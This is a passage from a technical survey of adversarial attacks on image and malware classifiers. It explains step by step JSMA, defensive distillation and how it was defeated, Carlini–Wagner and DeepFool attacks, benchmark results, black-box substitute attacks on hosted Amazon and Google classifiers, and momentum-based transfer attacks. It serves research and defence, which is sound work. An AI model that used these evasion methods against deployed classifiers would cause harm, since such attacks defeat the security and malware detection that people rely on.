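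Suppose the logits for A, B and C are now 200, 100 and 0. At T = 100, they give the same probabilities as before: 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When the defender sets T back to 1, B's probability drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and C's to about 10⁻⁸⁷. C's probability is too small for the 32-bit format that the networks use, so the computer rounds it to zero. The corresponding derivatives also become zero, so an attack can't use them to choose how to change the input.

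However, multiplying every logit by 100 never changes which one is largest, so the labels stay the same and any image that fooled the network before still fools it. Researchers call it gradient masking when the gradients become useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist nearby.

Carlini and Wagner undid the effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. They then used the resulting probabilities in the saliency map and replaced the product a · |b| with the difference a − b. Under this rule, the two pixels that failed in the earlier example would score 4.9 and 5.5, so the attack no longer needs to search for pairs. For probabilities, b = −a, so the difference equals 2a and the attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

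With these changes, JSMA succeeded in 96.4% of attempts against a network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels against an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation made the network safer.

In their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner tested distilled networks against new optimization attacks that use the logits directly. The attacks succeeded every time under the L0, L2 and L∞ measures. For a random target on MNIST, the L0 attack changed an average of 19 pixels on the distilled network and 16 on the ordinary one. The training temperature was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example found. Adversarial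 examples made on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one.

Dividing the logits by T also restored the gradients for FGSM, but the distilled network still resisted the attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Researchers also disagree about the original, logit-based JSMA. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner in correspondence that they had used probabilities when they tested the defense. Logits are computed before the softmax, so their derivatives don't vanish, but Carlini and Wagner reported that the logit-based attack failed too. They argued that it treats all logits as equally important. For example, it rejects a change that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the change also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class has no real chance of being predicted. They thought the larger logits of a distilled network made this flaw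 worse.

Wiyatno and Xu (2018) found the opposite in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*. On networks distilled at T = 100, probability-based versions of JSMA succeeded on at most 5% of images, while logit-based versions succeeded on 95.6% to 100%. Their test was more lenient, because they counted only the easiest target for each image and set no limit on changed pixels. Still, larger logits alone can't explain a failure. If every logit is 100 times larger, a and b also grow by a factor of 100 and every score grows by a factor of 10,000, so the attack still picks the same pair. The flaw Carlini and Wagner describe is real, but it affects ordinary networks just as much.

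*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defense and proposes a revised version. Carlini and Wagner concluded more generally that stopping an attack not claimed to be optimal is little evidence that a defense will stop others. They advised researchers to find out why an attack fails before trusting a defense.

### Adding features to malware

JSMA changes a few features completely, which suits malware better than photographs. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) adapted it to Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They represented each app as a list of zeros and ones that record whether it has certain properties, such as a particular system call or access to the internet. Each feature can only switch between zero and one, so it can't change by a small amount such as 0.1.

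The attacker's changes must also leave the malware working, so Grosse and colleagues only added features, and only through entries in the app's manifest, a file packaged with its code. At each step, the attack computes the derivative of the "benign" output with respect to every permitted feature that the app lacks, then adds the feature with the largest positive derivative. It stops when the classifier labels the app benign, the limit on additions is reached, or no feature would help.

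This attack is simpler than the one on digits because there are only two classes. Their probabilities add up to 1, so any change that makes "benign" more likely makes "malicious" less likely by the same amount. The attack therefore does not need pairs of features or a product of two terms.

Grosse and colleagues trained their classifiers on DREBIN, a set of more than 120,000 Android apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. The classifiers reached up to 97% accuracy, and the attack made them misclassify up to 85% of the malicious apps. Distillation reduced this rate only slightly, although it had seemed to work well on images. Training the classifiers on fewer features did not help and could make the attack easier.

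### Improving the saliency map

JSMA requires the attacker to choose a target class and decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements. Their non-targeted version lowers the true class's output and stops once the model predicts any wrong label. Their Maximal JSMA considers every class and both brightening and darkening at each step, then makes the change with the highest score. It also records its changes so that it doesn't undo them.

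The extra choice in Maximal JSMA didn't always reduce the number of features changed. In one comparison, it changed an average of 14.1 pixels per MNIST image, while ordinary JSMA changed 17.9 even with the easiest of the nine targets. But on CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA changed more features than the ordinary attack, 19.1 compared with 15.5. The advantage of Maximal JSMA is that the attacker doesn't have to try every target to find the easiest.

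Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps, changing each pixel by 0.1 at a time and by no more than 0.5 in total. On MNIST, Maximal JSMA then had to change 31.5 pixels instead of 14.9, but the L2 size of the perturbation fell from 3.04 to 1.71.

Combey and colleagues developed Weighted JSMA to address the flaw that Carlini and Wagner had described. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and all others zero, and the second class is the target. The attack only needs to raise the target above the first class, but JSMA gives equal weight to lowering the logits of all the other classes, even those with zero probability. Weighted JSMA multiplies the derivative for each non-target class by that class's probability, so the first class counts 50 times as much as the third and the zero-probability classes don't count.

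These weights come from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log p_t / ∂x_i = (1 − p_t) ∂z_t/∂x_i − Σ_{k≠t} p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i

This is the negative of the cross-entropy gradient for the target. The improved saliency map therefore restores the loss gradient's weighting while keeping separate conditions for the target and the other classes.

A second version, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each derivative by the distance that the pixel can still move. A pixel with a value of 0.9 can only rise by 0.1, so brightening it achieves little even if its derivative is large. Combey and colleagues compared the three attacks on test images, with up to 112 or so changed features per attempt:

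| Attack | MNIST success | Pixels changed | CIFAR-10 success | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

Most of the gain in success came from using the probabilities, which adds only a few multiplications to each step. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack still found smaller perturbations. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it changed an average of 25 features and almost always succeeded, but it took at least 54 times as long as the new versions of JSMA.

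(The CIFAR-10 figures count each of a pixel's three colour values as a separate feature. Carlini and Wagner prefer to count whole pixels, because they don't consider an attacker who can change only one colour at a time realistic.)

Sheatsley and colleagues treated the saliency map as a component that other attacks could use. They combined the components of JSMA, PGD and several other methods into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and tested these on seven data sets. No attack was best in every setting. The ranking depended on the data, whether the network had been adversarially trained, and how the researchers measured the attacker's effort.

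### Sparse attacks without a saliency map

Finding the smallest L0 perturbation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and all practical attacks are approximations. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them in pairs. More recent methods can start by changing many pixels and then remove the unnecessary changes.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *σ-zero*. The L0 size jumps by 1 as soon as another feature changes, so it gives an optimizer no slope to follow. They replace it with a smooth function of the perturbation δ:

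Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 adds 0.99 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and no change adds nothing. The sum is close to the true count when the changes are either large or extremely small, and gradient descent can reduce it.

Each step of the attack uses gradient descent to reduce a loss plus this sum divided by the number of features. The loss is positive while the network classifies the image correctly and zero once it misclassifies it, so the attack first looks for a misclassification and then focuses on reducing the number of changes. Gradient descent tends to leave many tiny changes, so the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the image is misclassified, which removes more changes, and falls when the network returns to the correct label. The attack keeps the successful image with the fewest changes.

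Unlike JSMA, σ-zero needs only one backward pass per step, regardless of the number of classes, and it doesn't search through pairs of features. It can therefore attack ImageNet classifiers. Cinà and colleagues tested it on 18 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, most of which had defenses against adversarial examples. It outperformed more than ten other sparse attacks in success rate, number of changed features and speed, and it always succeeded when allowed to change enough features. They don't list JSMA among those attacks, so the results don't directly measure how much sparse attacks have improved since 2015.

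## Cost, success and perturbation size compared

L-BFGS, FGSM, BIM and JSMA solve different problems, so a fair comparison has to cover how much computation each attack requires, how often it succeeds and how large its perturbations are under a stated measure.

### Counting gradients

The table counts backward passes for one image, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack | What it differentiates | What it fixes or minimizes | Measure | Goal | Backward passes |
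|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | Loss for the target class | Minimizes size plus loss, for several values of c | L2 | Targeted | Up to 5,000 at CleverHans's default settings |
| FGSM | Loss for the true class | Fixes ε | L∞ | Untargeted | 1 |
| BIM | Loss for the true class, again after each step | Fixes ε | L∞ | Untargeted | 20 at ε = 16 |
| Least-likely class | Loss for the lowest-ranked class, again after each step | Fixes ε | L∞ | Targeted | 20 at ε = 16 |
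| JSMA | Logits of all classes | Fixes the change per pixel and tries to change few pixels | L0 | Targeted | About 160 for a typical success on MNIST |

The JSMA figure of 160 backward passes follows from the results of Papernot and colleagues. A successful attempt changed 32 pixels on average, two per iteration, so it took 16 iterations, each requiring the derivatives of ten logits. They computed the derivatives forward through the network, so 160 is the equivalent for an implementation that uses backpropagation. A more efficient version could use 32 passes, two per iteration, because the saliency map needs only the target logit's derivatives and the sum of the other logits' derivatives, and a single backward pass can compute that sum.

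Besides computing gradients, JSMA scores pairs of input values. An image with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the attack scores 306,936 pairs in its first iteration on MNIST and about 4.7 million over 16 iterations. Papernot and colleagues found that building the saliency maps took more computation than any other step. Each adversarial image still took less than a second to produce on a machine with a Xeon E5-2680 v3 processor and an Nvidia K5200 graphics card.

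The pair search becomes a serious obstacle on larger images. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, which gives

268,203 × 268,202 / 2 ≈ 36 billion pairs.

An ImageNet image has 342 times as many inputs as an MNIST image but about 117,000 times as many pairs for JSMA to search. Carlini and Wagner put the work at 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) per step, which is roughly the number of pairs if each is counted twice. They had already made the CleverHans version of JSMA 50 times faster but still could not run it on ImageNet. When they dropped the pair search, the success rate fell sharply, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet image. This result reflects the computation the search requires and doesn't show that ImageNet classifiers resist sparse perturbations, since Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack succeeded on every image.

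An exact search doesn't have to score every pair, although Carlini and Wagner describe this computation as inherent. A pair's score rises when the target's derivative a rises or the others' sum b falls. If two other pixels both have a higher a and a lower b than some pixel, that pixel can't belong to the best pair, because replacing it with at least one of the two would improve the score. Discarding such pixels first could leave far fewer pairs to score.

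FGSM and BIM are fast because they compute few gradients. JSMA is instead designed to change few pixels, and it can be slow. Its perturbations are small only in L0, the number of pixels changed. Turning 32 black pixels white gives an L2 size of √32, or about 5.7, which is more than three times the average size of the L-BFGS perturbations that fooled the two small sigmoid networks.

### DeepFool and measured times

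Counts of backward passes leave out other computation, so measured times are a useful check. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed L-BFGS and FGSM alongside their own new attack, DeepFool. DeepFool is untargeted and looks for a small L2 perturbation, using repeated linear approximation to reach the decision boundary instead of a general-purpose optimizer.

For a two-class linear classifier, DeepFool takes the shortest path to the boundary:

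r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the earlier four-input example, the logit f(x) is 1 and the weights w are (2, −1, 3, −2), with a squared length of 18. DeepFool therefore moves the input by −w/18, a distance of 1/√18, or about 0.24. FGSM needs ε = 1/8 to reach the same boundary, a distance of 0.25.

With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between its score and the current class's score by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients. Suppose class A leads B by 2 and C by 3, and the gradient differences have lengths of 4 and 10. The estimated distances are 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so the attack moves towards C even though B has the higher score. On a nonlinear network, it recomputes the gradients and repeats the step until the label changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli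 and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough, although the method doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

Their main results give each perturbation's L2 size as a fraction of the image's own L2 size, with the time to attack one image:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 in 110 ms | 1.0 in 20 ms | 0.25 in over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 in 50 ms | 0.39 in 10 ms | 0.12 in over 2 s |
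| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 in 1,100 ms | 0.12 in 180 ms | 0.024 in over 50 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 in 220 ms | 0.13 in 50 ms | 0.039 in over 7 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 in 510 ms | 0.035 in 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 in 800 ms | 0.047 in 80 ms | – |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times come from a mid-2015 MacBook Pro without GPU acceleration, and the ImageNet times from a GTX 750 Ti graphics card. On the four smaller networks, FGSM was at least 140 to 280 times faster than L-BFGS, but its perturbations were three to five times larger. DeepFool took about four to six times as long as FGSM on these networks and found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS.

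At these speeds, L-BFGS was impractical for training on adversarial examples. Attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once on the Network in Network model would take 2.5 hours with FGSM on that laptop, about 15 hours with DeepFool and at least 29 days with L-BFGS.

The comparison of sizes is less fair to FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave every image the same ε, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the data. Images that needed only a tiny change therefore got the ε required for much harder ones, whereas DeepFool and L-BFGS fitted the perturbation to each image. Measuring size in L2 also puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because it was designed for L∞.

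Their second comparison removes the mismatch in measures by using an L∞ version of DeepFool. Sizes are now the largest pixel change divided by the image's largest pixel value:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

FGSM's perturbations were now about two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times under L2. The shared ε probably explains some of the remaining gap, but it can't explain all of FGSM's weakness, because on some data sets even a very large ε left some images correctly classified.

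### Carlini and Wagner's return to minimization

Carlini and Wagner went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had set, minimizing the size of a perturbation that reaches a chosen class. They also kept the penalty form and the search over c, but put the constant in front of the loss:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Their most important change was to f. For a target class t, they replaced cross-entropy with the target's shortfall in logits:

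f = max(highest logit among the other classes − z_t, 0)

If the logits for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and C is the target, the shortfall is 2. It falls to zero once C's logit matches the highest of the others, and the optimizer then only shrinks the perturbation. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so the optimizer can still reduce it by raising C's probability after the label has changed.

Carlini and Wagner also changed how the attack keeps pixels within range. L-BFGS-B enforces the limits itself, but most optimizers don't. They wrote each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for any value of w, and let the optimizer adjust w. This allowed them to use Adam, a common optimizer for training neural networks. Adam gave results of the same quality as plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, but it was faster.

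They chose the loss by comparing seven functions on 1,000 attacks. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, but its average perturbations were about a fifth to a third longer than those of the logit loss. They called cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but three losses that used the classes' probabilities did much worse, reaching the hardest targets in only 17% to 59% of attempts.

Their explanation is that a probability-based loss is almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. A c large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later, when the perturbation's size has little influence on the optimization. The target's logit rose almost linearly along the path from the image to the adversarial example (correlation above 0.9), so one value of c can suit the whole path. This explains the failure of the probability-based losses better than it explains the smaller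 deficit of cross-entropy, which is not flat when the target is improbable.

The other two measures, L0 and L∞, needed different algorithms. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least and permanently restores it to its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. JSMA does the reverse, starting with no changed pixels and adding them. For L∞, minimizing the largest change directly makes the optimizer shrink the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. The L∞ attack instead penalizes every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10% after each success.

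Carlini and Wagner compared these attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 images from each data set. For FGSM and BIM, they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image, which is fairer than a shared ε. The averages below are for randomly chosen targets, with pixels from 0 to 1, and success was 100% unless the table gives another rate:

| Attack | Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
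| Carlini and Wagner | L0 | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA, using logits | L0 | 56 | 58 | Could not run |
| JSMA, using probabilities | L0 | 45 | 110 | Could not run |
| Carlini and Wagner | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| BIM | L∞ | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

The averages cover only successful attempts, so they make FGSM look better than it was by leaving out the images on which it failed. Its success rates were low partly because the attacks were targeted. BIM succeeded almost every time on the same task. Its perturbations were only 8% larger than the new attack's on CIFAR-10 and 19% larger on MNIST, so recomputing the gradient had closed most of the gap between FGSM and the new attack.

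Carlini and Wagner state that their attacks found closer adversarial examples in every case, but BIM found closer ones in one case. When both attacks could use the easiest target for each CIFAR-10 image, BIM's average change was 0.0078 and theirs was 0.0092. Their attack had a clearer advantage on hard ImageNet targets, reaching the least likely class with an average change of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for BIM.

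JSMA's greedy search was much further from the best known result, changing about three to eight times as many pixels as the new L0 attack. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the new L2 attack's perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

The smaller perturbations took far more computation. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 backward passes per image, 40 times the CleverHans ceiling for L-BFGS. Most of these iterations were unnecessary, because Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. They didn't publish exact times because only some of their implementations ran attacks in parallel. Their L2 and L∞ attacks were roughly 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones (10 times slower than BIM), and their L0 attack was roughly 2 to 10 times slower than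 their improved JSMA. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is acceptable for an attacker but too slow to use inside a training loop.

### Rankings under an equal budget

An attack that uses 200,000 backward passes has an advantage over one that uses 20, so *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gave every attack the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

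FGSM and BIM use a fixed ε, so the benchmark searches for a distance for each image. It starts at ε = 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, doubles or halves ε until it has one value that works and one that fails, and then narrows the interval between them.

The score compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. Plotting a network's accuracy against ε gives a falling curve, and a stronger attack leaves less area under it. With R for the area of a rectangle whose height is the network's accuracy on unaltered images and whose width is the ε at which the combined best attack reduces accuracy to zero, the score is

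(R − area under this attack's curve) / (R − area under the best curve).

If R is 0.09, the best area is 0.03 and an attack's area is 0.04, the attack scores 0.05/0.06, or 83%. These are the L∞ scores on CIFAR-10, where the average covers one undefended and four defended networks:

| Attack | Undefended network | Average of five networks | Backward passes on the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
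| Auto-PGD, targeted version | 99.5% | 97.6% | 659 |
| Auto-PGD | 99.0% | 97.5% | 938 |
| BIM | 98.4% | 94.6% | 990 |
| DeepFool | 67.0% | 46.8% | 47 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 61.0% | 63.0% | 756 |
| FGSM | 56.2% | 62.9% | 20 |

BIM came close to the top eight years after its publication. It scored 98% on ImageNet, within about a point of the best attack. FGSM was among the weakest attacks on CIFAR-10. A larger budget can't help it much, because its direction is never updated and only ε can be tuned. DeepFool beat FGSM on the undefended network, in line with the results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, but FGSM scored higher on all four defended networks, including one where DeepFool scored only 0.9%.

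The L∞ attack that outperformed BIM in most of the 2016 comparisons scored far below it here, probably largely because the limit of 2,000 passes has to cover the search for c as well as the optimization. The L2 version did better, scoring 96% on the undefended network in the same software library.

BIM's score, like Auto-PGD's, depended on the software library. With an L2 limit, it was 97.4% on the undefended network in Foolbox but 34.2% in ART. Cinà and colleagues used each library's default settings, so the scores reflect particular implementations, not just the algorithms.

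Nearly all of the strongest attacks make the length of a step independent of the size of the gradient, as the sign function does in FGSM and BIM. None of the attacks that ranked first uses a fixed step size.

The benchmark doesn't include L-BFGS, and it lists JSMA without a score. Under the L0 norm, σ-zero ranked first, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet.

No single attack matched the combined best result on every image, so an evaluator gains by running several. AttackBench gives each attack its own allowance, so five attacks could use up to 10,000 passes per image. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) extends the benchmark to groups of attacks that share one total budget, so a group gets no more computation than a single attack.

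## Transfer to other models and to printed photographs

A company that runs a classifier on its own servers usually keeps the weights secret, so an attacker can't compute the classifier's gradients. But an adversarial example made on one model often fools another, so the attacker can compute gradients on a different model, called the source, and send the adversarial images to the company's model, the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this transfer between separately trained networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the networks' shared linear behaviour.

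### Training a substitute for a hidden model

The source should resemble the target as closely as possible. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained one on the target's own answers. They assumed an attacker who sees only the label for each input, without probabilities, and who has no large set of training images. To attack a digit classifier, this attacker takes five steps:

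1. Collect a few images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the images to the target and record the labels it returns.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set and return to step 3.

The new images come from a sign step on the substitute:

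x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_y/∂x)

Here y is the label that the target assigned to x, F_y is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is 0.1 for pixel values from 0 to 1. The step raises the output for the assigned label, whereas FGSM raises the loss. The step is meant to direct queries to inputs where the substitute's output changes quickly. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

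Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To save queries, the attacker can extend only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third, for a total of 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 after six rounds. When the sign of λ was reversed every few rounds, the substitute agreed with a neural-network target on 89% of test images after nine rounds, compared with 78% without the reversals.

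The first target was a network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but no information about its design. They then started one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes reached accuracies of only 81% and 67%, but MetaMind's network still misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the FGSM examples made on them with ε = 0.3, on pixels from 0 to 1.

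They repeated the attack on MNIST classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the substitute. The table shows the targets' error rates, again with ε = 0.3:

| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
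| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both targets misclassified about 8% of ordinary digits, so the attack caused nearly all of these errors. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression, which helps explain why 800 queries were enough for a substitute of the same kind. But the neural-network substitute also worked, so the two models don't need to be of the same type. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends this to attacks on hosted classifiers whose learning technique the attacker doesn't know.

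These targets were easier to attack than a typical commercial product, because Papernot and colleagues had trained all three through their own accounts, on a simple data set that they knew. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google trained a ready-made service such as Google Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data. The budget of 0.3 also allows changes that are plainly visible on a digit.

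The substitute attack also got around defensive distillation. FGSM examples made on a substitute fooled a distilled MNIST network at every temperature Papernot and colleagues tried, probably because the substitute had learned only from the target's labels and so had ordinary gradients.

JSMA can replace FGSM in the final stage, but to fool the target it has to change far more pixels than it needs to fool the substitute. Papernot and colleagues therefore let it continue after the substitute's label had changed. On average, 14.7% of the examples fooled the target when JSMA altered 7.14% of the pixels, and 55.5% did when it altered 28.57%, or 224 pixels. People began to misread many JSMA digits at a level well below 28.57%, so many of the examples that transfer may also be unclear to people.

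Papernot and colleagues compared the two methods at the same total change, moving every pixel by 0.4 with one and 40% of the pixels by 1 with the other. The adversarial examples transferred about equally well, and which method did better depended on the substitute's architecture.

### Transfer between Inception networks

Digits are a mild test, and an attacker who can't query the target at all must rely on a source trained independently of it. Kurakin and colleagues measured this kind of transfer on ImageNet with four networks. Networks A and B were both Inception v3, trained from different random weights and with the images in a different order. Network C was an Inception v3 with another activation function, and D was the newer Inception v4. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 random images with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. These are the results for examples made on A and sent to B:

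| Attack | A's top-1 error | Share of examples that fooled A and also fooled B | B's top-1 error on all images | B's top-5 error on all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% | 28% |
| BIM | 78% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Least-likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% | 12% |

The third column counts only images that A classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. By this measure, attacks that fooled their source more often transferred less often. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit by exploiting details of one network's weights that another network doesn't share. They recommended one-step attacks for anyone without access to the target's weights.

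Much of the gap between FGSM and BIM comes from how the third column selects images. Network A classified roughly 780 of 1,000 ordinary images correctly. Assuming the images it already got wrong stayed wrong, FGSM fooled it on about 430 of the 780 and BIM on about 560. Transfer rates of 56% and 46% then correspond to about 240 images for FGSM and 260 for BIM. BIM therefore transferred at least as many successful examples, but its rate also included failures on harder images where FGSM had not fooled A. Without the selection, B's top-1 errors under the two attacks were 52% and 51%.

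Selection doesn't explain the whole difference between FGSM and BIM. FGSM's transferred examples also caused more serious mistakes, pushing the true class out of B's five highest-ranked classes for 28% of all images, compared with 17% for BIM. The least-likely class method transferred badly by every measure. It was almost perfect on A but raised B's top-1 error by only about ten points, from its ordinary level of about 22% to 32%.

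For all three attacks, raising the budget ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of examples that fooled the source model by less than 1%, but increased the number that transferred by more than 20%.

### Adding momentum

If an iterative attack transfers badly because it follows one network's peculiarities, one remedy is to make its direction steadier. Dong and colleagues did this by adding momentum to BIM. Their attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and takes the sign of that total:

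g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t, y) / ‖∇J(x_t, y)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

Dividing each gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries prevents an unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps. The constant μ sets how quickly the weight of earlier gradients decays. The best value was about 1, and at exactly 1 the weight doesn't decay.

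Suppose one pixel's normalized gradient entries over four steps are 3, −1, −1 and 2, in some small unit. BIM moves the pixel up, down, down and up, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 3, 2, 1 and 3, which are all positive, so momentum moves the pixel up four times.

Dong and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly, which removes both the ordinary errors and the selection effect from the comparison. With ε = 16 and ten steps, examples made on Inception v3 gave these success rates:

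| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| BIM with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

FGSM transferred better than plain BIM in ten of the twelve pairings among these four networks, so the earlier observation was right, though the size of the effect had been exaggerated. The advice based on it was wrong, because the momentum attack transferred best in all twelve pairings and was as strong as BIM on the source network. As the number of steps grew from one to ten, BIM's transfer rate gradually fell, while the momentum attack's stayed high.

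Dong and colleagues explain the improvement by analogy with training. Different networks have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small exceptional regions of its own, and a steadier path is less likely to end in one of them. They also mention the simpler possibility that pixels that keep moving in the same direction travel further, which gives the perturbation a larger L2 size within the same ε. But size alone can't explain the result, because FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε and still transfers less well.

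A second remedy is to attack several source models at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, computed the gradient of the combined loss and tested the examples on a fourth, left-out network. When they left out Inception v3, FGSM fooled it on 45.7% of images, BIM on 72.1% and BIM with momentum on 87.9%. Plain BIM now beat FGSM by a wide margin whichever of the four networks they left out. An attack that has to fool three networks together gains less from fitting the details of any one of them.

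### The NIPS 2017 competition

Google Brain, a research group at Google, organized a contest for the machine-learning conference NIPS 2017 that tested these methods against defenses their inventors hadn't chosen. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted programs for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defenses. In the final round, the organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished images and ran the defenses on the results. Each batch of 100 images had a randomly chosen ε of 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and a time limit of 500 seconds. The attacks couldn't query the defenses, so they had to rely on transfer.

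Dong's team placed first among 91 untargeted attacks with a method that took ten momentum steps on the averaged logits of eight networks. Its examples fooled the defenses 78.2% of the time. The organizers' FGSM baseline fooled them 34.6% of the time and placed 44th. The winning attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch, compared with 17 for FGSM, but the fourth-placed attack scored 76.9% in 76 seconds.

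Averages over many opponents hide large differences. The winning attack fooled the defense that resisted it best on only 13.6% of images, while the second-placed attack fooled every defense on at least 34.1%. The winning defense, also by Dong's team, used a network trained to remove perturbations. It correctly classified 95.3% of all adversarial images, but only 11.8% of those from the attack it handled worst. No defense kept its accuracy above 53.6% against every attack.

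The contest wasn't a pure test of transfer, either. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which describes a defense that trains on examples made on other networks, reports that most of the final submissions built on a network released with the paper. The winning attack used that network as one of its eight sources, so some of its success was probably closer to that of a white-box attack. This overlap matters even more in the targeted track, which the same team won by reaching the chosen class 40.2% of the time. The team saw no transfer of its targeted examples, so it attacked networks in common use.

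Changing the image before each gradient computation improved transfer further. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combines random resizing and padding with momentum. Against reproductions of the competition's top defenses and its baselines, this attack succeeded on 73.0% of images, compared with 66.4% for the winning submission. The perturbation has to work on many slightly different versions of the image, which again makes it harder to fit one network's details.

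### Transfer attacks in 2025 and 2026

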